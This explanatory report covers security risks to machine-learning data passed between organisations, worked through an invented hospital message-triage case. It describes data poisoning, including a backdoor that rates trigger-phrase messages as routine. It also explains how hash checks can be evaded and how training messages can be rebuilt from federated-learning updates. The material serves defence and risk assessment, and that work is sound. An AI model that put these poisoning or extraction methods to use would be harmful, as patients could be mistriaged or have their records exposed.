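# Cybersecurity threats to machine-learning data shared between organisations

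## Who handles a machine-learning system's data, and what can go wrong

Outsiders, suppliers or insiders can steal or alter the data that organisations share when they build and run a machine-learning system. The system learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules, so those examples are worth stealing, and anyone who can change them gains some control over what the system later does.

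Most organisations rely on suppliers for some of this work, meaning outside organisations that store, label, process or carry the data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps such relationships using more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and other public documents. The map contains about 9,700 organisations, including cloud firms, annotation companies, model developers and application builders. It is densest around the 36 large model providers from which the search began. Because public documents leave out private deals, a hospital's contract with a small labelling firm would probably not be on it.

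### The path of one record

In a hypothetical case, three hospitals want a model that sorts patient messages by urgency, so that a nurse reads the most urgent ones first. One patient writes that the chest pain is back and the new tablets cause dizziness. The patient's hospital stores the message with a name, a date of birth and a record number. It owns the record, so it can read and change all of it and decide who else gets a copy. Each later handover crosses a trust boundary, a point where data passes from one party's control to another's.

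The message goes first to a labelling firm, whose staff must be able to read it to mark it "urgent", "soon" or "routine". They cannot change the hospital's original, but they choose the label the model will learn from. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a separate point of attack, because a labeller with legitimate access can falsify the data while creating it and also sees whatever is in it.

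The data then goes to a cloud trainer, a company that rents out computers for training. Those computers usually hold the messages in readable form while they work, even if the stored files are encrypted. An administrator there, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can read the messages, swap files or alter the trained model.

In this invented case, the model developer supplies a general language model and adapts it to the hospitals' messages. Its engineers choose which messages to use, clean them, write the training program and hold the finished model. They can read any message they train the model on, and can change the model's behaviour in ways the hospitals would struggle to detect.

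The record leaves the hospital again once the model is in service. When the same patient writes a month later, the hospital's software attaches the earlier message as background and sends both to a reseller, a firm that sells access to models it does not run. Encryption protects the text until it reaches the reseller's server, which decrypts it and forwards the request to a hosting company that runs the model. The reseller and the host can each read the full text, keep a copy, and change either the text or the model's answer before passing it on. The host can also substitute a different model.

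That last change can happen without an attacker. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management in Critical Applications*, describe a hypothetical hospital chatbot that normally uses a medical model but silently switches to a general one when the medical one is unavailable. They propose that the hospital forbid this switch in its requirements, which it can do only if it knows that two models are involved.

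The nurse is at the end of the invented chain and sees the message and the model's rating. The nurse cannot inspect the training data or the model, but can still change the system if the developer collects the nurse's corrections as labels for the next round of training. Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile feedback can get into training data this way.

In practice, one company often fills several of these roles, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists intermediaries as a separate group alongside infrastructure, model and data providers. Data from the web also involves people who never agreed to take part. Sheh and Geappen distinguish those who create data, those who host it, those who compile it into collections and those who use it. A compiler may hold only a list of links, and the creators and hosts of the linked data may not know that the collection exists.

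### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A model is, at bottom, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training feeds the model an example, measures how far its output falls from the wanted one, and adjusts each weight slightly to shrink that error. In the simplest version the rule is:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The label is the output the model is trained to produce, so a false label changes the weights as strongly as a true one, but in the wrong direction.

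Developers train large language models in two rounds. They first pre-train the model on huge collections of text, from which it learns language in general, and then fine-tune it on a smaller, targeted set, such as the hospitals' labelled messages. Inference means running the finished model on new input to get an output. A language model's input is called the prompt, and it includes any attached documents, code or credentials. Inference ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights, so an altered prompt spoils one answer, whereas altered training data can affect every answer until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

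By the time the invented hospitals' model is running, the patient's message may exist in seven forms:

- the raw record, with the name and record number attached;
- the label, a single word in a separate file, which takes one keystroke to change;
- the model weights, from which an attacker can sometimes extract pieces of the training text;
- embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage so that software can search for similar ones;
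- prompts, where the message turns up again as background to a later question;
- logs of prompts and answers, which suppliers keep for billing, debugging and abuse checks;
- backups of any of these, often on another system with its own passwords and its own deletion date.

Attackers can extract sensitive information from embeddings, which look anonymous, according to work cited in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026). An inventory that lists only the raw records will miss most of the places where the data can leak.

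### Theft and tampering

Security specialists call protection against unauthorised reading confidentiality, and protection against unauthorised change integrity. (They usually add availability, the assurance that the system works when people need it.) Both harms can occur in training and in inference. For the invented hospitals:

| | Theft (confidentiality) | Tampering (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
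| Training | An intruder copies patient messages from the labelling firm's server | A labeller marks chest-pain messages as "routine" |
| Inference | A reseller's employee reads prompts in a log | An intruder at the reseller changes "urgent" to "routine" in the answers |

They call for different defences. Encryption stops a thief who lacks the key, and does nothing about a labeller who lies.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something an attacker wants. Chen and colleagues cite attacks in which poisoning one in every 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) was enough to degrade a model's medical answers. Some poisoning makes a model worse in general, while some creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored version of the hospitals'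 model might rate every message correctly except those containing a certain phrase, which it would always rate as routine.

Two standard tools detect tampering when data passes from one party to another. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The hospital computes the hash before sending its messages, the cloud trainer computes it again on arrival, and a mismatch means that the file has changed. An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash defeats this check. The second tool, a digital signature, also detects this kind of replacement. It is a cryptographic mark that shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The sender creates it with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

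Neither tool tests whether the data was correct originally. Once a labeller's false label is signed, it passes every later check. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's copy of a guide from cyber agencies in eight countries, warns that verification compares a file with its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

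### Why nobody may notice

The first reason is that each organisation can generally see and control only the components it manages, as Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They give the example of an imagined workplace chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a mental-health crisis, a separate model writes the reply, and a formal report goes on file. Every component has worked as built, but the employee cannot tell which one turned a passing remark into a formal report. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) takes the same view of the chain from a regulatory perspective, and adds that the firms that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically able than its developer.

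Open models, whose weights anyone can download, only partly solve this problem, according to Neumann and Singh, because the software around them can stay hidden. Theft is even harder to see from a distance, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If somebody copies the invented hospitals' messages at the labelling firm, the hospitals' own systems show nothing unusual. Only the firm's access logs might show the copying, and the hospitals would learn of it only if the firm kept those logs, read them and was willing to report it.

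The second reason is that a model trained on altered data still runs, and usually still scores well. The training program reduces the error against whatever labels it receives, whether or not they are correct, and finishes normally. Suppose the invented hospitals test their model on 5,000 messages, ten of which mention a drug whose training labels an attacker has falsified. A clean model gets 4,700 right, or 94%. The poisoned model gets the same results except that it misses those ten, so it scores 93.8%. A difference that small would be unlikely to prompt an investigation. If the same dishonest labeller had also labelled the test messages, the poisoned model's wrong answers would count as correct, and its score might even rise.

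### The 2025 joint guidance on AI data security

*AI Data Security* (NSA, May 2025) is the most direct official treatment of these problems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its advice is non-binding, but CISA (2025) encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to adopt it.

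The agencies organise the work by six lifecycle stages from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and match each stage to three risk areas.

| Stage | Main work on data security | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Model the threats; build in security and privacy from the start | Data supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Check integrity and origin; encrypt; limit access; collect no more than necessary | Data supply chain, maliciously modified data |
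| Build and use model | Protect data from tampering; secure the training environment | Data supply chain, maliciously modified data |
| Verify and validate | Test security, including by simulated attack; recheck data integrity | Data supply chain, maliciously modified data |
| Deploy and use | Control access; secure transmission, storage and interfaces; watch for odd behaviour | All three |
| Operate and monitor | Reassess risks; watch for breaches; plan for incidents; delete data securely | All three |

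The agencies want testing repeated whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, which would cover the nurse's corrections. The six stages are broad, though. Batzolis and colleagues divide the same process into 32, starting a new stage wherever different people gain access or different material is exposed. They give labelling its own stage, whereas the six-stage version includes it under "collect and process", so a hospital working through the table could easily forget to ask who the labellers are.

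Ten practices apply across the stages. Three deal mainly with tampering: using reliable sources and tracking provenance (the record of where data came from, who changed it and how), verifying files with hashes, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. Five deal mainly with theft: classifying data by sensitivity and restricting access accordingly, encrypting it, keeping it on certified storage devices, using privacy-preserving techniques such as masking names, and wiping drives before reusing or discarding them. The last two, trusted computing infrastructure and continuing risk assessment, serve both purposes. The NSA and its partners also advise giving a system's output the same classification as its input. For example, an urgency rating with a summary of the patient's message attached is still patient data, so it would get the same classification as the message.

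The data supply chain, one of the three risk areas, covers inaccurate or malicious data from others, including datasets gathered from the web, as well as data that the recipient fails to protect. Maliciously modified data covers deliberate poisoning, but the agencies also include missing documentation, statistical bias and accidental duplicates in this category. Data drift happens when real input gradually diverges from the model's training data. It doesn't require an attacker, and the agencies give the example of an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres. They also offer a rough rule for telling drift from an attack.

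All three risk areas are mostly about data being wrong. Theft has no risk area of its own, though the document covers it in the practices and in a short passage on attackers who reconstruct training data from a model's outputs. The invented hospitals are probably most worried about a supplier leaking patient messages, so the ten practices are the more useful half of the document for them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published broader guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026, with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NCSC-NZ also carries this guide, which supplements the May 2025 document. It covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. For conventional data protection, it refers readers to separate advice on AI data security. The March additions,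 listed in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), include quarantining outside data until it has passed tests and checking that models perform as expected. The agencies match the guide's risks to NIST's (2025) catalogue, which sorts attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The newer guide does cover theft, with entries on the exposure of training data and on suppliers with poor security. It also tells organisations to obtain full visibility of their AI supply chains and to keep a bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a system. This advice is sound but hard to follow when each supplier sees only its own part, and Batzolis and colleagues note that an attacker can forge such inventories or use an overly detailed one to find targets. The guide offers little information on how often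 these attacks happen. It cites surveys without naming them and states that joint reporting has confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. The May 2025 guidance explains how attackers do this and what it might cost them, but describes no actual incident.

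## Mapping where the data goes and ranking the risks

The security agencies advise organisations to obtain full visibility of their AI supply chains. This starts with mapping everywhere the data goes. Organisations then use the map for threat modelling, which means predicting what an attacker could do at each point and deciding which threats to address first.

### The hospital case in full

The three invented hospitals pool 200,000 past patient messages, using 195,000 for training and keeping 5,000 for testing. Five outside companies handle the data: the labelling firm, the model developer, the cloud trainer whose computers the developer rents, the reseller and the hosting company.

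A sixth company, which is easy to overlook, stores the files of the labelling firm, the developer and the reseller. The hospitals have no contract with it.

### Drawing the map

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every dataset and every copy of it, including backups, exports and test files.
2. Draw each transfer as an arrow from the holder to the recipient.
3. Mark the trust boundaries that the arrows cross.
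4. For each transfer, record who holds the encryption keys, how long the recipient's copy lasts and which subcontractors receive it.
5. At each boundary, ask what someone could read, alter or withhold, and who would notice.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls such a drawing a data-flow diagram. It recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the transfer protocol, and many teams draw the trust boundaries as dashed red lines. The guide suggests meeting for at least two hours, the first to agree on how the system works and the second to find threats. It also tells teams to limit the exercise mainly to their own system and whatever connects to it directly. That limit is sensible for a software team, but the hypothetical hospitals' map would then stop at the reseller and leave out the next company, which runs the model.

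The keys matter because a storage company that holds nothing but encrypted files cannot read them, whereas one that also manages the keys can. As a table, the invented hospitals' map looks like this:

| Transfer | What crosses | Who holds the keys | How long the copy lasts | Subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals to labelling firm | 200,000 messages | Labelling firm, storage company | 90 days after labelling ends | Storage company, freelance labellers |
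| Labelling firm to developer | 200,000 messages with labels | Developer, storage company | No end date agreed | Storage company |
| Developer to cloud trainer | 195,000 labelled messages, training program | Developer, cloud trainer | 30 days after training | None declared |
| Developer to hosting company | Model weights | Developer, hosting company | As long as the model is in service | Unknown |
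| Hospitals to reseller | New message, earlier messages from the same patient | Reseller, storage company | 30 days, in logs | Storage company |
| Reseller to hosting company | The same text | Hosting company | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hospitals to developer | Nurses' corrections, with the messages | Developer, storage company | Until the next round of training | Storage company |

The trained weights and the urgency ratings travel back along the same routes, and a complete map would give them rows of their own.

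The "unknown" cells are probably the most useful part of the table, because they show what the hospitals cannot find out from their own systems. To fill them in, the hospitals have to ask someone else, write a duty to disclose subcontractors into the contract, or test where a prompt actually goes. The storage company appears in four of the seven rows and holds keys in all four, which a list of the hospitals' contracts would not show.

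### Copies that maps leave out

In separate advice on AI systems, Microsoft warns teams to model the system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. Those documents often omit copies of the data that someone made for good reason but never recorded.

Many of these data flows start at the running model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes software that records requests, outputs, retrieved documents and user ratings, then feeds these records back into training and testing. So a message that a patient writes next year, and that the invented hospitals send out only to get a rating, could end up in the developer's permanent test set.

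Missing copies tend to give themselves away in small inconsistencies. In the invented case:

- Logs: the reseller keeps logs for 30 days, yet its support engineer can look up a message from two months ago.
- Evaluation sets: the developer reports a score on 6,200 test messages, although the hospitals set aside only 5,000.
- Debugging copies: a bug report quotes a patient's words, because an engineer pasted in the message that made the program crash.
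- Chat transcripts: the hospital's network records show traffic to a chatbot that is not on the map, because staff have been asking it to explain odd ratings.

The hospitals can also look for such copies by sending a made-up message with an unusual phrase through the whole chain and asking every company to search for the phrase a month later. Any hit without a row in the table is a copy the hospitals had missed. A clean result doesn't prove much, because a company can search only the places it remembers.

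According to Batzolis and colleagues, most security frameworks for AI leave out decommissioning, when an organisation takes a system out of service. A team that uses one of these frameworks to map its data may also miss old copies that several suppliers still hold.

### How far real supply chains can be traced

Real chains are much larger than the invented one. Cesarano and Monperrus measured only the software, using a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together collect data, train models and run them. A language model suggested candidates for each job, and the researchers kept those they could confirm were used in real products. They then used standard tools to list the packages (ready-made pieces of software) that each project relies on.

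The 48 projects name 4,664 packages directly, and following the chain of dependencies leads to 11,508. Of the about 392 million lines of code, 82.6 million belong to the chosen projects, so for every line an operator selects, dependencies add almost four more. A hospital supplier would not necessarily run all 48 projects, so the total is not a typical footprint. However, the count omits components that package tools cannot detect, such as drivers for graphics processors.

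The same paper defines traceability as the ability to list and verify everything that went into a model or dataset and everything that came out of it. Its main example of poor traceability is LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could automate the withdrawal, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

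Models are harder to trace than ordinary programs for two reasons. A model can be derived from several others, for example when a developer merges two models or trains a small one to imitate a large one. Training also involves some randomness, so a second run on the same data produces different weights and cannot confirm what happened in the first. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of where a model came from. The hypothetical hospitals should therefore ask for that record before training starts, since the developer cannot reconstruct it later. Suppliers may resist, because such records can reveal trade secrets or increase their legal liability.

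*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) gives some idea of how far untraced material spreads. It covers 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. A security database had flagged them all, usually because opening the file could run hidden code. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names and checked which other models, packages and web applications used them.

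| Where the flagged models turned up | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in public code | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Code repositories naming at least one | 5,040 |
| Software packages from such repositories | 185 |
| Further models built on a flagged one | 419 |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

One flagged model, a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 web applications. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. Tracing a model back to its parent is also difficult, because only 22.2% of the flagged models declare one. Some of the rest may have no parent, but users cannot tell which.

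Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and found none that included a hash check or any other check of provenance. Their method keeps only the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers. The headline counts may also overstate the exposure, because a model's name in a file does not prove that anyone ran the model or that an attacker exploited it, and the most frequently named model exists mainly for automated software tests. But the search also missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, and the researchers think the true exposure is probably larger.

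The hypothetical hospitals need to give the developer's general language model its own row on the map, listing its source and the models it was derived from.

### Applying STRIDE to one transfer

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft devised for finding threats. Its name comes from the initials of six categories, and a team goes through all six for every element of the data-flow diagram. Here is the result for one arrow in the invented case, the transfer of labelled messages from the labelling firm to the developer:

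| Category | Example | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (a false identity) | An outsider with a stolen password uploads a file as the labelling firm | The labelling firm, if it reads its upload records |
| Tampering | An intruder changes "urgent" to "routine" in the finished file | The developer, if it compares hashes |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A labeller denies setting a false label, and the firm has no record of who set it | Nobody |
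| Information disclosure | An employee of the storage company copies the messages | The storage company only |
| Denial of service | An intruder deletes the file just before training | Everybody, at once |
| Elevation of privilege | A freelancer with access to one batch gets access to all 200,000 messages | The labelling firm, if it reads its access logs |

Information disclosure, tampering and denial of service correspond to what someone could read, alter or withhold. Spoofing and elevation of privilege can put someone in a position to do so, and repudiation matters afterwards, when the hospitals try to find out who did it. Someone could also withhold data selectively, for example by removing only the messages about one drug. The developer would then receive a file that opened normally, and only a count of the messages would show that some were missing.

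Elevation of privilege is easy to underestimate when a project uses many tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) gives the example of a user who has limited permissions in the data versioning system but broad permissions in the software release system, and so can change the model without touching the data.

The checklist works best for people new to the subject, and Microsoft cautions that it cannot replace thinking like an attacker. A team should write down its assumptions and ask what happens if they are false. One of the guide's examples is the assumption that all authenticated users mean well. In the invented case, a labeller who logs in properly and enters false labels breaks that assumption. An academic adaptation, *STRIDE AI*, starts from the security properties that each machine-learning asset should have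 and uses them to choose controls.

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, supply questions that fit shared data better. They tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and the company that provides it. They imagine a firm that trains a model on oil prices from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and feeds the model false prices, and nothing in the firm's own systems looks wrong. Their questions include:

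- If someone tampered with your data, how would you know?
- Can your data provider report a compromise to its customers?
- Could you trace a problem to the moment it entered the dataset?
- Can you go back to an earlier version of the model?

The questions are old by the standards of the field, but Microsoft still refers readers to them in its newer guidance.

The answer to "who would notice" should name a person and a method. In *Machine learning principles*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks designers how they would spot a sudden rise in errors, and points out that they can't rely on the model to report it. A team that sees the rise may still blame natural drift in the data for damage that an attacker caused, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

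### What the NIST and MITRE catalogues add

STRIDE applies to any software, so it contains no list of attacks on machine learning. NIST's catalogue fills part of that gap. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe six capabilities that an attacker may have: control of the training data, of its labels, of the model, of the source code, and of the input that the model receives in use, plus the ability to send the model queries. Matching these to the parties on the map shows which attacks each of them could carry out. In the invented case:

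| Party | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Training data, labels |
| Developer | Training data, labels, model, source code, queries |
| Cloud trainer | Training data, labels, model, source code |
| Reseller | Input in use, queries |
| Hosting company | Model, input in use, queries |
| Any patient | Input in use |

The last row is there because of backdoors. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor attack normally requires control of both the training data and the later input, since the attacker must plant the trigger and then use it. A dishonest labeller can alter the training data and needs only an accomplice on a hospital's patient list to supply the later input, because any registered patient can write a message.

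The NIST catalogue is limited for this purpose because, as Batzolis and colleagues point out, it treats everything before deployment as a single training stage. It also deliberately excludes conventional cyberattacks, such as breaking into the platform on which a model runs. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that for an attacker who can get into the system, these are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the research literature. For example, someone who stole the labelling firm's password could read patient messages directly, without having to reconstruct them from a model's outputs.

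MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, covers both kinds in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS (2026) sorts techniques under 16 tactics, or attacker's aims, from reconnaissance to theft and sabotage. Each technique also has a maturity grade, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" is the middle grade, and "Realized" is for techniques that attackers have actually used. Some grades that matter to the invented hospitals are:

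| Technique | Grade |
|---|---|
| Using stolen passwords or access keys | Realized |
| Supplying a compromised model | Realized |
| Hiding malicious code in a model file | Realized |
| Replacing a packaged program in a supplier's software store | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning a model's weights | Demonstrated |

The grades help a team decide what to deal with first, but they measure evidence, not likelihood. Victims usually discover malicious code eventually, whereas a well-poisoned model may never be noticed, so the lower grade for poisoning partly reflects how hard it is to detect. The catalogue also changes quickly, so a ranking from last year needs review. MITRE (2026) has moved to monthly releases and reports adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in one project.

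### What each extra party adds

Even a chain of careful companies becomes riskier as it grows. Suppose each of the five outside companies in the invented case has a 3% chance of a breach in any one year. The figure is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. Each company then has a 97% chance of getting through the year safely, and if the breaches are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times:

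chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.97^5 = 1 − 0.859 ≈ 14%

A sixth company with the same risk would bring this to about 17%. Over three years, the chance of at least one breach among the original five is about 37%.

This calculation assumes that breaches are independent, which is doubtful because three of the five companies use the same storage company. Suppose that this shared supplier accounts for one percentage point of the 3% risk at each of those three. The chance of at least one breach in a year falls slightly, to about 12%, because one break-in at the supplier replaces what would have been separate breaches. But the chance that all three companies lose data in the same year rises from about 1 in 37,000 (0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03) to about 1 in 100. If the original 3% left out the storage company, the risks are higher than these figures, because the storage company is an additional party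 that could be breached.

Shared suppliers also weaken checks against tampering. In the example, the labelling firm and the developer use the same storage company, so an intruder there could change both copies of the labels in the same way, and the hospitals would find no mismatch when they compared them. The comparison is much more useful if the hospitals keep one of the copies themselves.

Software that two suppliers share can expose them both, just as a shared company can. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026 attackers got into the build process of LiteLLM, a widely used program for sending requests to language models, and published a version that stole cloud passwords and other credentials. Any two suppliers that installed that version were exposed together, even if they appeared unrelated. In their reference set, 51 million of the 82.6 million directly chosen lines of code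 belong to infrastructure that data collection, training and inference all share.

### Ranking the invented hospitals' risks

A useful entry in the ranking states who the attacker is, what they need beforehand, what they do and what happens as a result. Microsoft recommends this form because nobody can tell what to fix from a vague entry such as "data breach at supplier". The hospitals in the invented example can then rank the entries by how much harm each attack would do, how strong the evidence is that such attacks happen, and how long it would take to notice one.

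By that standard, the storage company ranks first. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password could copy all 200,000 messages, because the company holds the keys. Attackers routinely use stolen passwords. The hospitals would hear of the theft only if the storage company told a supplier and the supplier told them.

False labels rank second. There is less evidence of such attacks, but a single dishonest labeller could affect the rating of every later message on a chosen subject, and at present nobody in the chain would notice. There is a case for ranking them first, since a missed heart attack is worse than a leaked message. The hospitals can reduce the risk cheaply by having their own nurses relabel a random sample, and this may deserve to go ahead of fixing a more serious problem that takes a year of negotiation.

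The reseller's logs rank third. They hold at most 30 days of messages if the reseller keeps to its stated limit, but this entry could move up once the hospitals can fill in the two "unknown" cells for the hosting company's copy. A failure at the reseller or the host ranks last because everyone would notice it within minutes and the nurses could go back to reading messages in the order they arrive.

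## Training and running models without handing over readable data

The storage company and the reseller's logs rank high on the hypothetical hospitals' list of risks because both hold messages in readable form. The table lists several ways the hospitals can change this, ordered from those that let the partner see the most to those that let it see the least.

| Method | What the partner sees | Main cost | What can still leak |
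|---|---|---|---|
| Sending less | Readable messages with fewer identifying details | Lost detail, staff time | Identities, worked out from the details that remain |
| Federated learning | Each hospital's changes to the model | Training computers at every hospital | Messages reconstructed from those changes |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Only the sum of the changes | A more fragile process, and poisoned changes that are harder to trace | Whatever the sum reveals |
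| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Encrypted data | A slowdown of between 1% and 40% | Timing and message sizes, or everything if an attacker breaks the hardware |
| Computing on encrypted data | Encrypted or split data | A slowdown of up to 10,000 times | The result, to whoever receives it |

### Sending less

The simplest protection is to share only the data a model needs. A model that sorts messages by urgency needs the text and perhaps the patient's age and sex, so the invented hospitals can delete the name, address and record number fields before sharing the data.

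The model uses earlier messages from the same patient as background, so each patient's messages must be linked. A pseudonym links them by replacing the patient's record number with a code. Making the code with an ordinary hash of the record number gives little protection. If record numbers have seven digits, only ten million exist, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second can match every code to its patient in ten seconds. Random codes avoid this problem, as long as the table that matches them to patients never leaves the hospital. Using different codes for each supplier also makes it harder for a thief to link files stolen from two of them.

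Masking replaces a sensitive detail with a realistic false one, so that "Margaret on Ward 6" becomes "Helen on Ward 2". The NSA and its partners recommend it for training data, and advise choosing replacements that preserve the overall distribution of values. Masking free text is difficult. If 60,000 of the invented hospitals' 200,000 messages contain a name and the software catches 99% of them, 600 names remain in the file. The software can also remove too much, for example by mistaking "Parkinson's" for a surname and replacing a diagnosis needed for training.

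Even perfect masking of names would not make the patients anonymous, because ordinary details are often unique in combination. Take a district of 10,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 29,200 possible dates of birth, and so 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. For any one patient, the chance that nobody else in the district has the same combination is:

(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 84%

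Anyone with a list of local names and birth dates could therefore identify most of the records. Replacing the birth date with a ten-year age band leaves only 16 combinations, each shared by about 625 people. The text of a message is harder to anonymise. A patient who mentions giving birth to twins on the day of a local flood would be easy to identify, and no list of fields to delete would include that detail.

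The hospitals can share synthetic data instead of real messages. They train a model on the real messages and give the partner only the ones it generates. Synthetic data is useful for testing software but riskier as training data, because the model can memorise and repeat a rare message, and can under-represent the unusual cases that a triage nurse most needs to catch. Differential privacy limits memorisation but usually reduces accuracy.

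However much the hospitals remove from the messages, the partner still receives text that people can read. Labellers need readable text, but no one needs to see the messages during training, when a computer adjusts the model's weights.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, each party keeps its data and sends only model updates to a coordinator. In the invented case the developer would coordinate, and one round would go like this:

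1. The developer sends the current model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own messages for a while.
3. Each hospital subtracts the old weights from the new ones and sends back the difference, called the update.
4. The developer averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more messages, and adds the average to the model.
5. The next round begins, and the process continues until the model stops improving.

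Suppose the hospitals hold 100,000, 60,000 and 35,000 training messages, and that their updates would change one particular weight by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.04. The developer changes it by:

(100,000 × 0.02 − 60,000 × 0.01 + 35,000 × 0.04) / 195,000 ≈ +0.014

and does the same for every other weight.

Because the messages stay at the hospitals, the training has to happen there too, so each hospital needs computers for it and someone to run them. Each hospital also has to send and receive large updates, 14 gigabytes in each direction per round for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes per weight, although many projects avoid this by training only a small add-on to the model. The developer's engineers can also no longer look at the messages to find out why the model gets some of them wrong.

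Federated learning also covers only training. Once the model is in service, new messages travel to whoever runs it, exactly as before.

### Rebuilding messages from updates

An update is a record of what the model learned from particular examples, and sometimes the examples can be read straight off it. Consider one unit in the first layer of a model. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias:

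output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Training requires the slope of the error with respect to each of these weights. If d is the slope with respect to the unit's output, the slopes for the three weights are d × x₁, d × x₂ and d × x₃, and the slope for the bias is d. Dividing any weight's slope by the bias's slope therefore gives that weight's input.

For example, if the private input is (3, 0, 2) and d = 0.5, the weight slopes are 1.5, 0 and 1, and the bias slope is 0.5. The coordinator divides each weight slope by the bias slope and recovers the input exactly. It doesn't need to know the training step size, which cancels out in the division.

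The division recovers the input exactly because the update came from a single example. If the update also included a second example, (1, 4, 0), with d = 0.5 again, the summed slopes would be 2, 2 and 1 for the weights and 1 for the bias. The division would then give (2, 2, 1), which is the average of the two inputs and matches neither.

Text can also leak through the rows of numbers that a language model stores, one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In many models, a training step changes a word's row only if the word appeared in the training text, so the changed rows list the words in that text. Someone who sees changes in the rows for "chest", "tablets" and "dizziness" has learned a good deal without reconstructing a sentence. Developers commonly freeze these rows during fine-tuning, which prevents this leak.

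Stronger attacks can separate blended examples. DAGER, which Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost word for word from the updates of large language models, and the coordinator did not have to break any rules to carry it out. The attacker does need certain conditions:

- the model's weights, which a coordinator always has;
- an unaltered update from a single hospital;
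- a batch with fewer words and word fragments than the model's internal vectors have dimensions, typically a few thousand.

A hospital that sends one update after several passes through tens of thousands of messages is much better protected than one that sends an update after every small batch. The developer usually chooses how much training each update covers, so the hospitals should specify this in the contract. A dishonest coordinator can weaken the protection of large batches by sending out a model altered so that one message dominates the update.

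### Secure aggregation

Reconstructing training data works best on a single hospital's update. The coordinator needs only the total of all the updates, and secure aggregation lets it compute that total without seeing any individual update.

Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose the true updates for one weight are 5 at hospital A, 7 at B and 9 at C. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 4, and B and C share 6.

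| Hospital | True update | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10, +4 | 19 |
| B | 7 | −10, +6 | 3 |
| C | 9 | −4, −6 | −1 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The coordinator receives 19, 3 and −1, which look nothing like the true values. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds the numbers. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and wrap the sums around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so it reveals nothing about the original.

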